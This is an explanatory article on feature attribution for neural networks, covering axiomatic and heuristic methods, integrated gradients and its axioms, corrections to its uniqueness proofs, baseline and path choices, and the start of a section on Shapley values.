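# Axiomatic and heuristic feature attribution for neural networks

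## What is a feature attribution, and what makes a method axiomatic or heuristic?

A feature attribution explains one prediction of a machine learning model with a list of numbers, one for each input feature. A feature may be a pixel, a word or a patient's age, and its number is the amount it contributed to the model's output. Attributions are usually computed for neural networks, because a network computes its output from a very large number of learned weights, and nobody can tell from those weights why one chest X-ray scored high for pneumonia.

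Researchers have proposed dozens of attribution methods over the past decade or so, and these methods often give different attributions for the same prediction. Their inventors defend them in two ways. Some state axioms, which are properties that any acceptable attribution should have, and prove that their method satisfies them. Others start with a sensible way to measure importance and then test whether it works.

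Few users seem to choose between methods on these grounds. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had worked with explanation methods. Feature attribution was the most popular class, used by 70.6%, and respondents named 16 techniques within it. Asked why they had picked their method, 52.9% cited ease of implementation or good documentation, 47.1% popularity, and 29.4% rigorous research backing. The sample is small, and people who like explanation tools may have been more willing to respond.

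### Model, attribution and baseline

A trained model is a function $f$ that takes $n$ features, $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$, and returns a single number, such as a price, a probability or, for a network that sorts images into many classes, the score of one chosen class. An attribution is a vector $\phi = (\phi_1, \dots, \phi_n)$, where $\phi_i$ is the contribution of feature $i$ to the output. $\phi_i$ is positive if the feature raised the output and negative if it lowered it.

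Saying that a feature contributed to an output requires a point of comparison. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) therefore define every attribution relative to a baseline, a second input $x'$ that represents the absence of whatever the features convey. They argue that when people blame an event on a cause, they implicitly compare what happened with what would have happened without that cause. For object recognition networks, they suggest using a black image as the baseline.

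A prediction can also be compared with an average over many inputs. *Shapley Values*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's online textbook, describes a model that predicts a price of 300,000 euros for an apartment, when its average prediction is 310,000 euros. The attribution therefore has to explain a shortfall of 10,000 euros. One possible attribution assigns +30,000 euros to the nearby park, +10,000 to the floor area, 0 to the second-floor location and −50,000 to the ban on cats.

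The user has to choose the baseline, because the model doesn't determine one. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, advise users to ask what they want to measure differences against, and expect this to require knowledge of the field. They used an all-zero image for handwritten digits, because the background of those images is zero. For DNA sequences, where an all-zero input would be meaningless, they used the background frequencies of the four letters.

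The gradient of $f$ at an input is a list of slopes, one per feature. Each slope measures how fast the output changes when that feature increases slightly and the others stay fixed. Gradients are easy to compute, since training a network already depends on them. A ReLU, or rectified linear unit, is a standard network component that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so $\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$. Its slope is 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones, and the zero slope causes a problem discussed below.

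### A linear model

The function $f(a, b) = 3a - 2b$ outputs 4 at the input $(2, 1)$ and 0 at the baseline $(0, 0)$. Hardly anyone would dispute that feature $a$ contributed $3 \times 2 = 6$ and feature $b$ contributed $-2 \times 1 = -2$, which add up to the change in output, 4.

In a linear model, each feature's contribution is its weight times its difference from the baseline, $\phi_i = w_i (x_i - x'_i)$. If the baseline moves to $(1, 1)$, the contributions become 3 and 0, which add up to the new difference in output of 3. Feature $b$ contributes 0 because it has the same value in the input and the baseline.

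The gradient of this function is $(3, -2)$ everywhere, but these slopes are different from the inputs' contributions. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference with a model of an investor's capital after ten years, $C = 1.05 x_1 + 10 x_2$. An investor deciding where to put the next dollar should use the slopes, which favour $x_2$ by about ten to one. But if the investor put 100,000 dollars into $x_1$ and 1,000 into $x_2$, then 105,000 of the final 115,000 dollars came from $x_1$ and 10,000 from $x_2$, so the ranking flips. Both rankings are correct, but they answer different questions, and heatmaps are seldom labelled with the question they answer.

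The linear case also shows how an axiomatic argument works. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) starts from three properties proposed in earlier work. Completeness requires the attributions to add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. The dummy axiom gives zero to any feature the function does not depend on. Linearity requires the attributions of a weighted sum of models to be the same weighted sum of their attributions. The function that returns $a$ does not depend on $b$, so $b$ gets zero and completeness gives $a$ the whole difference in output, which is 2. In the same way, for the function that returns $b$, $b$ gets 1 and $a$ gets zero. Since $f$ is three times the first function minus twice the second, linearity requires any method with all three properties to return $(6, -2)$.

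### Interactions and flat regions

Neural networks are not linear, and common sense quickly fails as a guide to attribution in nonlinear models. One reason is interaction, where the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. *Feature Interaction*, another chapter of Molnar's textbook, illustrates this with a model of house prices. The model predicts 150,000 for a small house in a bad location, 250,000 for a big house in a bad location, and 200,000 for a small house in a good location. It predicts 400,000 for a big house in a good location, rather than the 300,000 it would predict if size and location acted separately.

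With the small, badly located house as the baseline, there is a difference of 250,000 to divide between size and location. If size is upgraded first, it accounts for 100,000 and location for 150,000. If location is upgraded first, it accounts for only 50,000 and size for 200,000. The extra 100,000 comes from the combination of the two, but an attribution gives scores only to individual features. Any way of dividing that amount between them is therefore a convention that needs justification.

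The other problem is saturation, where a function levels off. Sundararajan and colleagues use the one-feature network $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. Between the baseline $x = 0$ and the input $x = 2$, the output rises by 1, and $x$ is the only feature that could have caused this. But the gradient at $x = 2$ is zero, so a method that measures importance by the gradient at the input assigns $x$ zero importance.

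Removing a feature and measuring the change in output, the natural alternative to using gradients, can fail in the same cases. Shrikumar and colleagues describe a small network whose output rises with the sum of two inputs until the sum reaches 1, then stays constant. When both inputs are 1, setting either one to 0 doesn't change the output, because the other is enough to keep it at its maximum. The gradient is also zero for both inputs. Each input therefore looks irrelevant by either measure, although setting both to 0 would reduce the output from 1 to 0.

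Ancona and colleagues compared five common methods and proved that all five agree on a linear model when the baseline is zero. They then considered a requirement stronger than completeness, that the attributions for any group of features add up to the change in output when that group is removed. None of the five can satisfy this for groups of every size unless the model behaves linearly. One number per feature cannot fully record how the features work together, so any attribution for a real network leaves out some information, and methods can differ in what they leave out without any of them being mistaken.

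### Two kinds of justification

An axiomatic method is justified by arguing from stated properties. Ideally, a uniqueness theorem shows that exactly one method has all the properties, so anyone who accepts them has to accept the method. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) gives such a theorem for SHAP, which adapts the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Integrated gradients, proposed by Sundararajan and colleagues, similarly builds on the economics of cost sharing.

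A heuristic method is justified by a rationale rather than a theorem. LIME, for instance, fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the input and reports that model's coefficients. This is reasonable because a curved function is roughly straight over a small region, but it doesn't determine how the copies should differ from the original or how much each should count in the fit. The developer makes those choices and then checks whether the explanations look right and do well in tests. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, object that many popular methods consist only of an algorithm. LIME's inventors never defined which features would be correct to highlight, so the algorithm itself serves as the definition of importance, and there is no independent standard for judging its results.

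The line between axiomatic and heuristic methods is blurred. DeepLIFT, the method of Shrikumar and colleagues, passes contributions backwards through the network, layer by layer, using rules that Lundberg and Lee call intuitive but heuristically chosen. But Shrikumar and colleagues designed those rules to satisfy completeness, which they call "summation-to-delta". Ancona and colleagues found that the version they studied loses this property in networks that multiply signals together, as some networks for text do. LIME also satisfies an axiom, implementation invariance, because it uses only a network's outputs and so treats two networks that compute the same function alike.

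Axiomatic methods also require judgement. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) apply integrated gradients to the product $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the input $(1, 1)$. With baseline $(0, 0)$, each feature gets ½. With baseline $(1, 0)$, $x_1$ gets 0 and $x_2$ gets 1. The axioms hold in both cases, so they give no reason to prefer either baseline. Lundberg and Lee's uniqueness theorem likewise applies only once someone has defined the model's output when a feature is missing. It therefore seems best to call a method axiomatic if, once such choices are made, a set of axioms uniquely determines it, and heuristic otherwise, even if it satisfies several axioms.

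Researchers disagree about whether the axioms deserve their authority. Taimeskhanov and Garreau think completeness and the dummy axiom are too restrictive, and would keep only linearity. They show that, for smooth functions, any method that satisfies all three axioms equals the gradient times the distance from the baseline, plus a remainder that is bounded by the function's curvature under a further continuity condition. Known defects of this simple gradient formula might therefore carry over to every such method. But the bound is tight only when the function is nearly linear, so for a strongly curved network it allows the methods to differ considerably from the formula.

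### Faithfulness and plausibility

An attribution can be good in two unrelated senses, however its method is justified. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. A system that learned to imitate human-written explanations would produce very plausible ones, with no assurance that they were faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. If the explanation is persuasive but wrong, the judge may well be worse off than with no explanation.

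People cannot check an attribution's faithfulness by looking at it. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that anyone who understood the model well enough to tell whether an explanation was accurate would not need the explanation. Viewers can judge only plausibility, which is whether the highlighted features are the ones a sensible person would have used. Ancona and colleagues warn that this biases people toward heatmaps that match their expectations, at the expense of methods that may track the network more closely. The bias does the most harm when a network relies on a feature it shouldn't, which is also when attribution is most useful. For example, if a network diagnoses pneumonia from a hospital's watermark in the corner of the X-ray, a faithful heatmap highlights the watermark and looks wrong to a radiologist.

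An explanation can help users make better decisions without being faithful to how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the predictions with highlighted content words and so make better decisions, although the highlights had nothing to do with how the model worked. In Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey, the most common way of evaluating an explanation was to compare it with expert knowledge, at 44.1%. By Jacovi and Goldberg's argument, that checks plausibility. Another 23.5% of respondents either did not evaluate faithfulness or assumed it.

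There is no direct measurement of faithfulness to replace these habits. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a doctoral thesis, describes validating faithfulness as an open problem because researchers can only use proxies, which rest on different assumptions and can lead to different verdicts. Jacovi and Goldberg would also stop asking whether an explanation is simply faithful or unfaithful. They argue that because an explanation simplifies the model, a determined critic will always find some input on which it goes wrong, so it is more useful to ask whether the explanation is faithful enough for a given task or range of inputs.

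### The argument for axioms over tests

Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because they had lost confidence in such proxies. A popular test alters the pixels with the highest attributions and measures how far the network's score falls, on the assumption that a large fall means the method found the pixels that mattered. But the score may fall because the altered picture is unlike anything in the training data. Another test measures how much of the attribution lands inside a box that a person has drawn around the object. A low result might reflect the network's use of context rather than a flaw in the method. In one of Sundararajan and colleagues' examples, a photograph of a cabbage butterfly, some of the attribution falls on the leaf.

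A bad result can therefore come from the model, the altered data or the attribution method. Sundararajan and colleagues report that no empirical test they could think of distinguished these causes. A proof avoids the difficulty because it involves neither a particular network nor altered images. If a method satisfies completeness, it does so on every network to which the theorem applies, including badly trained ones, and no benchmark result can change that. Sundararajan and colleagues write that the axioms rule out artifacts of the method, but not those of the data or the network.

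Axioms exclude only the artifacts they mention. In the product example above, a method satisfies all of its axioms even though its answer changes with the baseline. Haufe and colleagues accept axioms as meaningful sanity checks but deny that they define a correct explanation, or one fit for a given purpose. Moshkovitz and colleagues go further, and in their checklist for research papers they mark down axiomatic claims that come with no evidence. The premise of the 2017 argument is also weaker than it can sound, because a failed search for a good test does not prove that none exists. Haufe and colleagues favour one candidate test, which uses artificial data generated so that the experimenter knows beforehand which features carry information about the answer.

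## How do axioms lead to integrated gradients?

Integrated gradients was a response to two problems with the attribution methods available in 2017. Gradients could miss a feature that had changed the output, and methods designed to avoid this could give different explanations for two networks that behaved identically. Sundararajan and colleagues turned each problem into an axiom and found a method that satisfied both. They then added more axioms to argue that no other method satisfied them all. Integrated gradients satisfies the axioms, with one technical exception, but the argument that it is the only method to do so was wrong and needed repair.

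### The axioms and the reasons for them

The sensitivity axiom requires that if the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and their outputs differ, that feature gets a non-zero attribution, because nothing else can have caused the change. Gradients violate this axiom in the one-feature example of saturation, $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$ with baseline 0 and input 2, where they give $x$ zero attribution even though the output changes from 0 to 1.

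Implementation invariance requires equal attributions for any two networks that compute the same function. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that attribution means assigning credit for an output to the inputs, a definition that doesn't mention the steps in between. They add that a network often has more weights than it needs, so two training runs can end with different weights that compute the same function. If the attributions differed between the two networks, the difference would come only from how training happened to go.

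Gradients satisfy this axiom, but DeepLIFT does not. DeepLIFT replaces the slope of each network component with a ratio: the change in its output from the baseline divided by the change in its input. These ratios can be nonzero where the slope is zero, but they don't combine across layers as slopes do. Sundararajan and colleagues compare two small networks, $\text{ReLU}(\text{ReLU}(a) - 1 - \text{ReLU}(b))$ and $\text{ReLU}(\text{ReLU}(a - 1) - \text{ReLU}(b))$, whose outputs are equal for every input. At $(3, 1)$, both return 1. With a zero baseline, the quantity inside the first network's outer ReLU goes from −1 to 1, so the output changes by only half as much, and DeepLIFT assigns 1.5 to $a$ and −0.5 to $b$. In the second network, that quantity goes from 0 to 1, so the output changes by the same amount, and DeepLIFT assigns 2 to $a$ and −1 to $b$.

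This axiom is more open to dispute than sensitivity. Two networks might compute the same outputs in different ways, and a method that satisfies the axiom must ignore the difference. It therefore cannot help someone who wants to know how a particular network computes its outputs.

Completeness, which makes the attributions add up to the change in output, matters most when people use the output as a number, such as an insurance premium. Sundararajan and colleagues applied their method to a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a given protein. For one molecule, bonded pairs of atoms contributed 46% of the score and all other pairs contributed −3%. These percentages would mean little if the attributions did not add up.

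The dummy axiom complements sensitivity by requiring zero attribution for any feature the function doesn't depend on. Linearity applies to linear combinations of models. If a lender averages the scores of two credit models, the attributions for the average should be the average of the two models' attributions. Symmetry requires two features to get equal attributions if swapping them never changes the output and they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline. For example, if a model depends only on $a + b$, there is no reason to favour $a$ or $b$ when their values match in this way.

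### Adding up gradients along a line

Integrated gradients gets past flat regions by averaging the gradient over the whole straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$, then multiplying each feature's average slope by the distance that feature has moved:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)\, d\alpha$$

Here $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. With a black baseline, the points in between are darkened copies of the input image.

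In the one-feature example, the line runs from 0 to 2. The output's slope is 1 over the first half and 0 over the second, so its average is ½. Multiplying by the distance, 2, gives an attribution of 1, which equals the change in output.

Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Let $g(\alpha) = f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))$ be the output at each point of the line. By the chain rule, its slope is

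$$g'(\alpha) = \sum_{i=1}^n (x_i - x'_i)\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big).$$

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives $g(1) - g(0) = f(x) - f(x')$ on the left and the sum of the attributions on the right.

The other axioms follow quickly from the formula. A feature the function ignores has slope zero everywhere, so its attribution is zero. The slope or integral of a weighted sum of functions is the same weighted sum of their slopes or integrals, which gives linearity. The gradients in the formula depend on the function, not on the network that computes it, so networks that compute the same function get the same attributions. If only one feature differs from the baseline, the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ is zero for all the others, and completeness assigns the whole change to that feature. Two interchangeable features with equal values at the baseline and at the input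 stay equal along the line between them, so their slopes match and they get equal attributions.

A computer replaces the integral with a sum over $m$ evenly spaced points:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x'_i)\, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\Big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\Big)$$

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 gradient calculations usually bring the sum within 5% of the integral, although a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. Completeness lets users check the approximation by comparing the sum of the attributions with the actual difference in output, and they can increase $m$ if the gap is large. In the one-feature example, ten steps give 0.8 (taking the slope at the kink as 0) and a hundred give 0.98, while the true value is 1. The check covers only the total, so errors in individual features can cancel out and go undetected.

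Sundararajan and colleagues assumed in their proof that $f$ is continuous and has a gradient almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, pointed out that these conditions don't guarantee completeness. For example, Cantor's staircase is continuous and rises from 0 to 1, but its slope is zero almost everywhere, so adding up its slopes gives 0 rather than 1. Lerma and Lucas proved completeness under two stronger conditions: the function's steepness must have an upper limit, as it does in common networks, and the gradient must exist at almost every point of the path.

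The condition on the path can fail. The function $\max(a, b)$ has no gradient where $a = b$, and this is true of every point on the line from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$, so integrated gradients is undefined there. Software will still return numbers, but they depend on how the function is written. Two equivalent forms are $\text{ReLU}(a - b) + b$ and $\text{ReLU}(b - a) + a$. Under the usual convention that a ReLU has slope 0 at 0, the first form gives all the credit to $b$ and the second gives it all to $a$, which violates both symmetry and implementation invariance. If a smooth approximation replaces the ReLU, each feature gets half. Ties like this could arise wherever a network takes a maximum over neighbouring parts of a uniform patch of an image, so they may be more common than the example suggests.

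### The claim that no other method will do

The uniqueness argument comes from the economics of cost sharing. Suppose several towns share a water system, and $f$ gives the cost of meeting their demands. An attribution is a town's share of the bill, and the baseline is zero demand. Integrated gradients corresponds to a rule that Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley introduced in *Values of Non-Atomic Games* (1974). Under this rule, all demands grow in proportion from zero to their final levels, and each town pays the extra cost that growth in its own demand adds along the way.

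Demands could also grow in another order. A path method adds up gradients along a chosen path from the baseline to the input, and different paths can give different attributions. Lerma and Lucas illustrate this with $f(a, b) = ab$, the baseline $(0, 0)$ and the input $(1, 1)$. In a unit square with $a$ on the horizontal axis, $a$'s attribution is the area below the path and $b$'s is the area above it. The diagonal path gives each feature ½. A path that raises $a$ first and then $b$ follows the bottom and right edges, so $a$ gets 0 and $b$ gets 1.

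Sundararajan and colleagues argued for integrated gradients in two steps. They cited a 2004 theorem by Eric Friedman as proof that only path methods satisfy completeness, linearity, the dummy axiom and implementation invariance. They then offered a proof that integrated gradients is the only path method that preserves symmetry. They acknowledged that averages over several paths, such as the Shapley value, can also satisfy all the axioms. Later work found fault with both steps.

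Friedman's theorem is about costs, which never fall when demand rises, and shares of a bill, which are never negative. A network's output can fall as a feature increases, and attributions can be negative. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, showed that the claim fails because of this difference. Their counterexample uses $f(a, b) = ab$ again, with baseline $(0, 0)$ and input $(1, 0)$. The output is 0 at both points, and $b$ does not change. A path from the baseline through $(0, 1)$ and $(1, 1)$ to the input gives $a$ an attribution of 1 and $b$ an attribution of −1. This method satisfies all four axioms, but the methods that Friedman's theorem describes use only monotone paths, on which each feature moves from its baseline value to its input value without turning back.

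Without that restriction, the four axioms allow absurd results. For the input $(1, 1)$, a path can circle the square $n$ times before ending at the input, and Lundstrom and colleagues calculate that this gives $a$ an attribution of $½ + n$ and $b$ an attribution of $½ - n$. When $n = 100$, these are 100.5 and −99.5, which still add up to the correct total of 1. They also found that two later uniqueness claims, both from 2020, relied on cost-sharing results in the same way and failed for the same reason.

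The symmetry step is flawed because the axiom applies only when two features have equal values in the baseline and equal values in the input. Lerma and Lucas constructed paths that are straight in those cases and curved in others. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2025) gives a simple version, in which features with different distances to cover move at different speeds. With baseline $(0, 0)$ and input $(1, ½)$, this path divides the product's output of ½ into 0.4 for $a$ and 0.1 for $b$, while the straight line gives each 0.25. Although they dispute the proof, Lerma and Lucas call their own counterexample artificial and see no reason to abandon straight lines.

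### Repairing the proof

Lundstrom and colleagues restored the missing condition as an axiom called non-decreasing positivity. It requires that no attribution be negative if the output never falls as features move from their baseline values towards their input values. This rules out the detour above, which gave $b$ a score of −1 although the output never fell between $(0, 0)$ and $(1, 0)$. The methods that satisfy this axiom along with completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom are exactly those that use one monotone path or average over several. The result extends to networks with ReLUs as long as the paths don't run along creases.

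Many methods, including the Shapley value, still fit that description. To single out integrated gradients, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn offer four sets of further axioms, several of them adapted from 1980s work on cost sharing.

| Axioms | Integrated gradients is the only one among |
|---|---|
| Symmetry, affine scale invariance | methods that use a single monotone path |
| Completeness, linearity, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance, proportionality | all baseline methods |
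| Completeness, linearity, dummy, symmetric monotonicity (and non-decreasing positivity if the network has ReLUs) | all baseline methods |
| A rule for products of powers, and continuity | all baseline methods, for smooth functions |

Affine scale invariance means that a change of units must not change the attributions. If someone converts a model's temperature input from Fahrenheit to Celsius and adjusts the model to match, temperature should keep the same attribution. The axiom is easy to accept because engineers routinely rescale inputs before training and would not want explanations to depend on the scale they chose. It forces the path to have the same shape for every baseline and input, apart from stretching.

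Proportionality applies to functions that depend only on the sum of their features. With a zero baseline, it requires each feature's attribution to be proportional to the feature's value. This is fair when investors put money into a common fund and receive a return on the total. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that the axiom seems more sensible in that setting than in machine learning.

Suppose one model's output is at least as steep in feature $j$ as another model's is in feature $i$, everywhere between the baseline and the input. Symmetric monotonicity then requires $j$ to get at least as much credit per unit of change as $i$. This comparison seems reasonable, but the axiom also gives zero credit to any feature with the same value in the input and the baseline. All monotone path methods do this, and it causes the best-known problem with black baselines, discussed below.

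The rule for products of powers divides the output in proportion to the exponents. With a zero baseline, $a^{100} b$ equals $2^{101}$ at $(2, 2)$, and integrated gradients attributes 100/101 of this to $a$. The Shapley value gives each feature half. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn find the integrated gradients split more equitable, but one could defend the equal split on the grounds that removing either feature reduces the output to zero. The rule also comes close to assuming its conclusion, because it specifies the integrated gradients result for simple polynomials, which the continuity condition then extends to other smooth functions.

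The uniqueness claim therefore holds again for anyone who accepts every axiom in one of these sets. Non-decreasing positivity and affine scale invariance seem hard to reject, while proportionality and the product rule are closer to preferences. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn do not expect a single best attribution method, and suggest using the more distinctive axioms to identify contexts where integrated gradients is preferable.

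### Choosing the baseline

The axioms don't determine which baseline to use. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend one with a score near zero, so that the attributions divide up the output itself. They say it should also contain no signal. For example, someone could alter a picture of a microscope very slightly so that its elephant score is zero, but if that picture were the baseline, the attributions might reflect the alteration as well as the input. For text, they use a vector of zeros in place of each word's numerical representation. No real word has this representation, but training tends to give unimportant words small vectors.

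A black baseline image contains no objects, but it gives black pixels no credit, even when the object itself is black, because the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ is zero for those pixels. In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) show an example where a network correctly recognises a killer whale but the attributions leave out the black parts of its body. A baseline of any other solid colour has the same problem with pixels of that colour. Similarly, if a baseline for medical records sets blood sugar to zero, a patient whose blood sugar is zero gets an attribution of zero for it, although that level would be fatal.

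Sturmfels and colleagues consider several alternatives:

- The valid image furthest from the input avoids the blind spot, but it contains a lot of information about the input and so hardly represents absence.
- A blurred copy of the input is an intuitive way to remove information. It favours fine detail, because a pixel that resembles its neighbours barely changes when blurred.
- Random noise has no preferred colour, but some of its pixels will match the input by chance and get too little credit.

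Averaging the attributions over many baselines reduces the effect of such chance matches. Expected gradients, one version of this, draws the baselines from the training data. The attributions then add up to the output minus the average output over the baselines, and Lundstrom and colleagues show that the other axioms have similar counterparts. The sum needs more samples to converge, and the user has to choose a distribution suited to the question instead of a single baseline. *FRInGe* (2026), which proposes another variant of integrated gradients, cites work in particle physics where averaging over background events gave more meaningful attributions than an all-zero input.

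For medical images, *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) keeps the requirement that the baseline's score be near zero, but adds that the baseline should be a realistic image that closely resembles the input. For a scan that shows disease, this would be a scan of nearly the same anatomy without the disease. A black image differs from the patient's scan in almost every pixel, so healthy tissue can receive credit too. A realistic healthy baseline mostly confines credit to the differences between the two scans. However, someone has to produce that image, and errors in it will show up in the attributions.

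The choice of baseline has a large effect on test results, even though integrated gradients satisfies the same axioms with each one. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) scored methods on 500 photographs by how well they found pixels whose removal lowers the network's score and whose restoration raises it. Integrated gradients scored 0.156 with a zero baseline, 0.272 with an average-colour image and 0.304 with a blurred copy.

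Sturmfels and colleagues ran their own deletion tests and did not name a best baseline, but they noticed that the blurred baseline did particularly well when the test also removed pixels by blurring them. A deletion test has to represent missing pixels in some way, and it may favour baselines that represent them the same way.

### Choosing the path

Sarpong and Commey point out that a straight line from a zero baseline may begin far from any training data, where training has not constrained the gradients. Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021), in *Guided Integrated Gradients*, found a related problem: at points along the line, the full gradient was about ten times larger than its component in the line's direction. Pixels that have little to do with the prediction can therefore pick up sizeable scores. These cancel when summed across the image but remain as noise in the scores of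 individual pixels.

Guided Integrated Gradients lets the network influence the path. At each step it finds the pixels with the smallest gradients, typically the lowest 10%, and moves only those towards their final values. This tends to postpone changes to pixels with large gradients. The user can also make the path return to the straight line at a fixed number of points, called anchors.

Kapishnikov and colleagues measured how well the attributions matched regions that people had marked. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the guided path raised one network's score from 0.655 to 0.712. On retinal scans it lowered the score from 0.833 to 0.619, but adding 20 anchors raised it to 0.863. Agreement with human markings is mainly evidence of plausibility. Another measure is based on the network's confidence when given only the highlighted regions. On this measure, the guided path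 with 20 anchors raised the same ImageNet network's score from 0.499 to 0.546.

Letting the path depend on the network can break linearity. Kapishnikov and colleagues show that their method keeps completeness, sensitivity, the dummy axiom, implementation invariance and symmetry, but they leave additivity, a part of linearity, for further study. A small example shows that additivity fails. For $ab$, with baseline $(0, 0)$ and input $(1, 1)$, both slopes are equal throughout, so the features move together and get ½ each. For $0.01a$, they get 0.01 and 0. Linearity would therefore give 0.51 and 0.5 for the sum, $ab + 0.01a$. But the extra term makes $a$'s slope slightly larger at the start, so $b$ moves first, while the output doesn't yet depend on it. This shifts half a unit of credit from $b$ to $a$, giving 1.01 and 0.

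*Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (Kavak and Wachinger, 2026) treats the baseline and the path as separate choices. By completeness, the baseline fixes the total the attributions must add up to, and the path only changes how that total is divided among the features. If the features don't interact, every path gives the same attributions. The paper compares 15 methods on three image collections and two networks. In the deletion test, the network's confidence should fall quickly as highlighted pixels are removed, so lower scores are better. In the insertion test, it should rise quickly as they are restored, so higher scores are better.

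| Baseline | Path | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Straight | 0.264 | 0.277 |
| Black | Guided | 0.227 | 0.261 |
| One noise image | Straight | 0.127 | 0.347 |
| One noise image | Average of 16 randomly bent paths | 0.099 | 0.417 |
| Average of 16 noise images | Straight | 0.090 | 0.458 |

Replacing the black baseline with a single noise image improved both scores more than the guided path did, with the same number of steps along the line. For the same amount of computation, averaging over 16 baselines also beat averaging over 16 paths, and it ranked first overall on seven of nine measures and second on the other two.

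Kavak and Wachinger also examined recent methods that use image-generating networks to curve the path, to try to keep the intermediate images realistic. With one generator, straightening the path improved results in 33 of 48 comparisons and worsened them in 3. With another, it improved results in 10 and worsened them in 13, so the case against curved paths is weaker. Using a single noise image with a straight path still gave better results than the second generator's full method in 23 comparisons and worse results in 5.

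Some of these curved paths can give credit to a black pixel even with a black baseline, because the pixel may change colour and then change back. But non-decreasing positivity excludes such paths. Averaging over baselines also lets black pixels receive credit, and it satisfies the axioms because every path is still straight.

The size of its lead is less certain, because the deletion test may favour the noise baselines. Kavak and Wachinger replaced deleted pixels with the average colour of the training images, and their noise is centred on mid-grey, which is much closer to that average than black is. Blurring favoured the blurred baseline for the same reason.

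## How do axioms lead to Shapley values and SHAP?

Integrated gradients follows a single path from the baseline to the input, whereas the Shapley value averages over many paths, each of which switches the features from their baseline values to their input values one at a time. Lloyd Shapley proposed the rule in 1953 for dividing a payoff among cooperating players, and proved that no other rule satisfies his axioms. His proof assumes that every group of players has a known payoff. A neural network has no output for an input with some of its features missing, so someone has to define one, and most disputes about Shapley attributions are about how to do this.

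### Averaging over orders of arrival

Let $N$ be a set of $n$ players and $v(S)$ the payoff that a group $S$ would earn by itself, with $v(\emptyset) = 0$. Suppose the players arrive one by one, and each receives the amount by which their arrival raises the payoff. These amounts depend on the order of arrival, so Shapley averages them over all $n!$ orders:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\pi} \big[v(P_i^\pi \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i^\pi)\big]$$

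Here $P_i^\pi$ is the set of players who arrive before $i$ in the order $\pi$. Many orders put the same players before $i$, and grouping them gives the more common version of the formula:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!} \big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

In the earlier house price example, size accounts for 100,000 in one order and 200,000 in the other, so its Shapley value is the average, 150,000. Location gets the remaining 100,000.

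Shapley's axioms apply completeness, symmetry, the dummy axiom and additivity to games. Completeness requires the players' shares to add up to $v(N)$. Symmetry requires equal shares for two players who would add the same amount to every group, and the dummy axiom gives nothing to a player who adds nothing to any group. Additivity requires that if two games are added together, each player's share is the sum of that player's shares in the two games.

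The uniqueness proof breaks a game into simpler ones, each with a fixed value that is produced only when every member of a particular group is present. The house example breaks into 100,000 for size, 50,000 for location and another 100,000 for having both. In each simple game, the dummy axiom gives players outside the group nothing, symmetry gives the members equal shares, and completeness fixes the total. By additivity, the shares from the simple games add up to those for the original game. The 100,000 for having both is therefore split equally, because size and location are interchangeable in that simple game.

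### Where integrated gradients gives a different answer

Sundararajan and colleagues compare the Shapley value with integrated gradients on $\min(a, b)$, the smaller of two numbers. With baseline $(0, 0)$ and input $(1, 3)$, the output rises from 0 to 1. If $a$ changes to its input value first, the output stays at 0 until $b$ changes too, so $b$ gets all the credit. If $b$ changes first, $a$ gets it all. The Shapley value averages the two orders and gives each variable ½. Integrated gradients follows the points $(\alpha, 3\alpha)$ from baseline to input, where $a$ is the smaller number. The slope along this path is 1 for $a$ and 0 for $b$, so $a$ gets 1 and $b$ gets 0.

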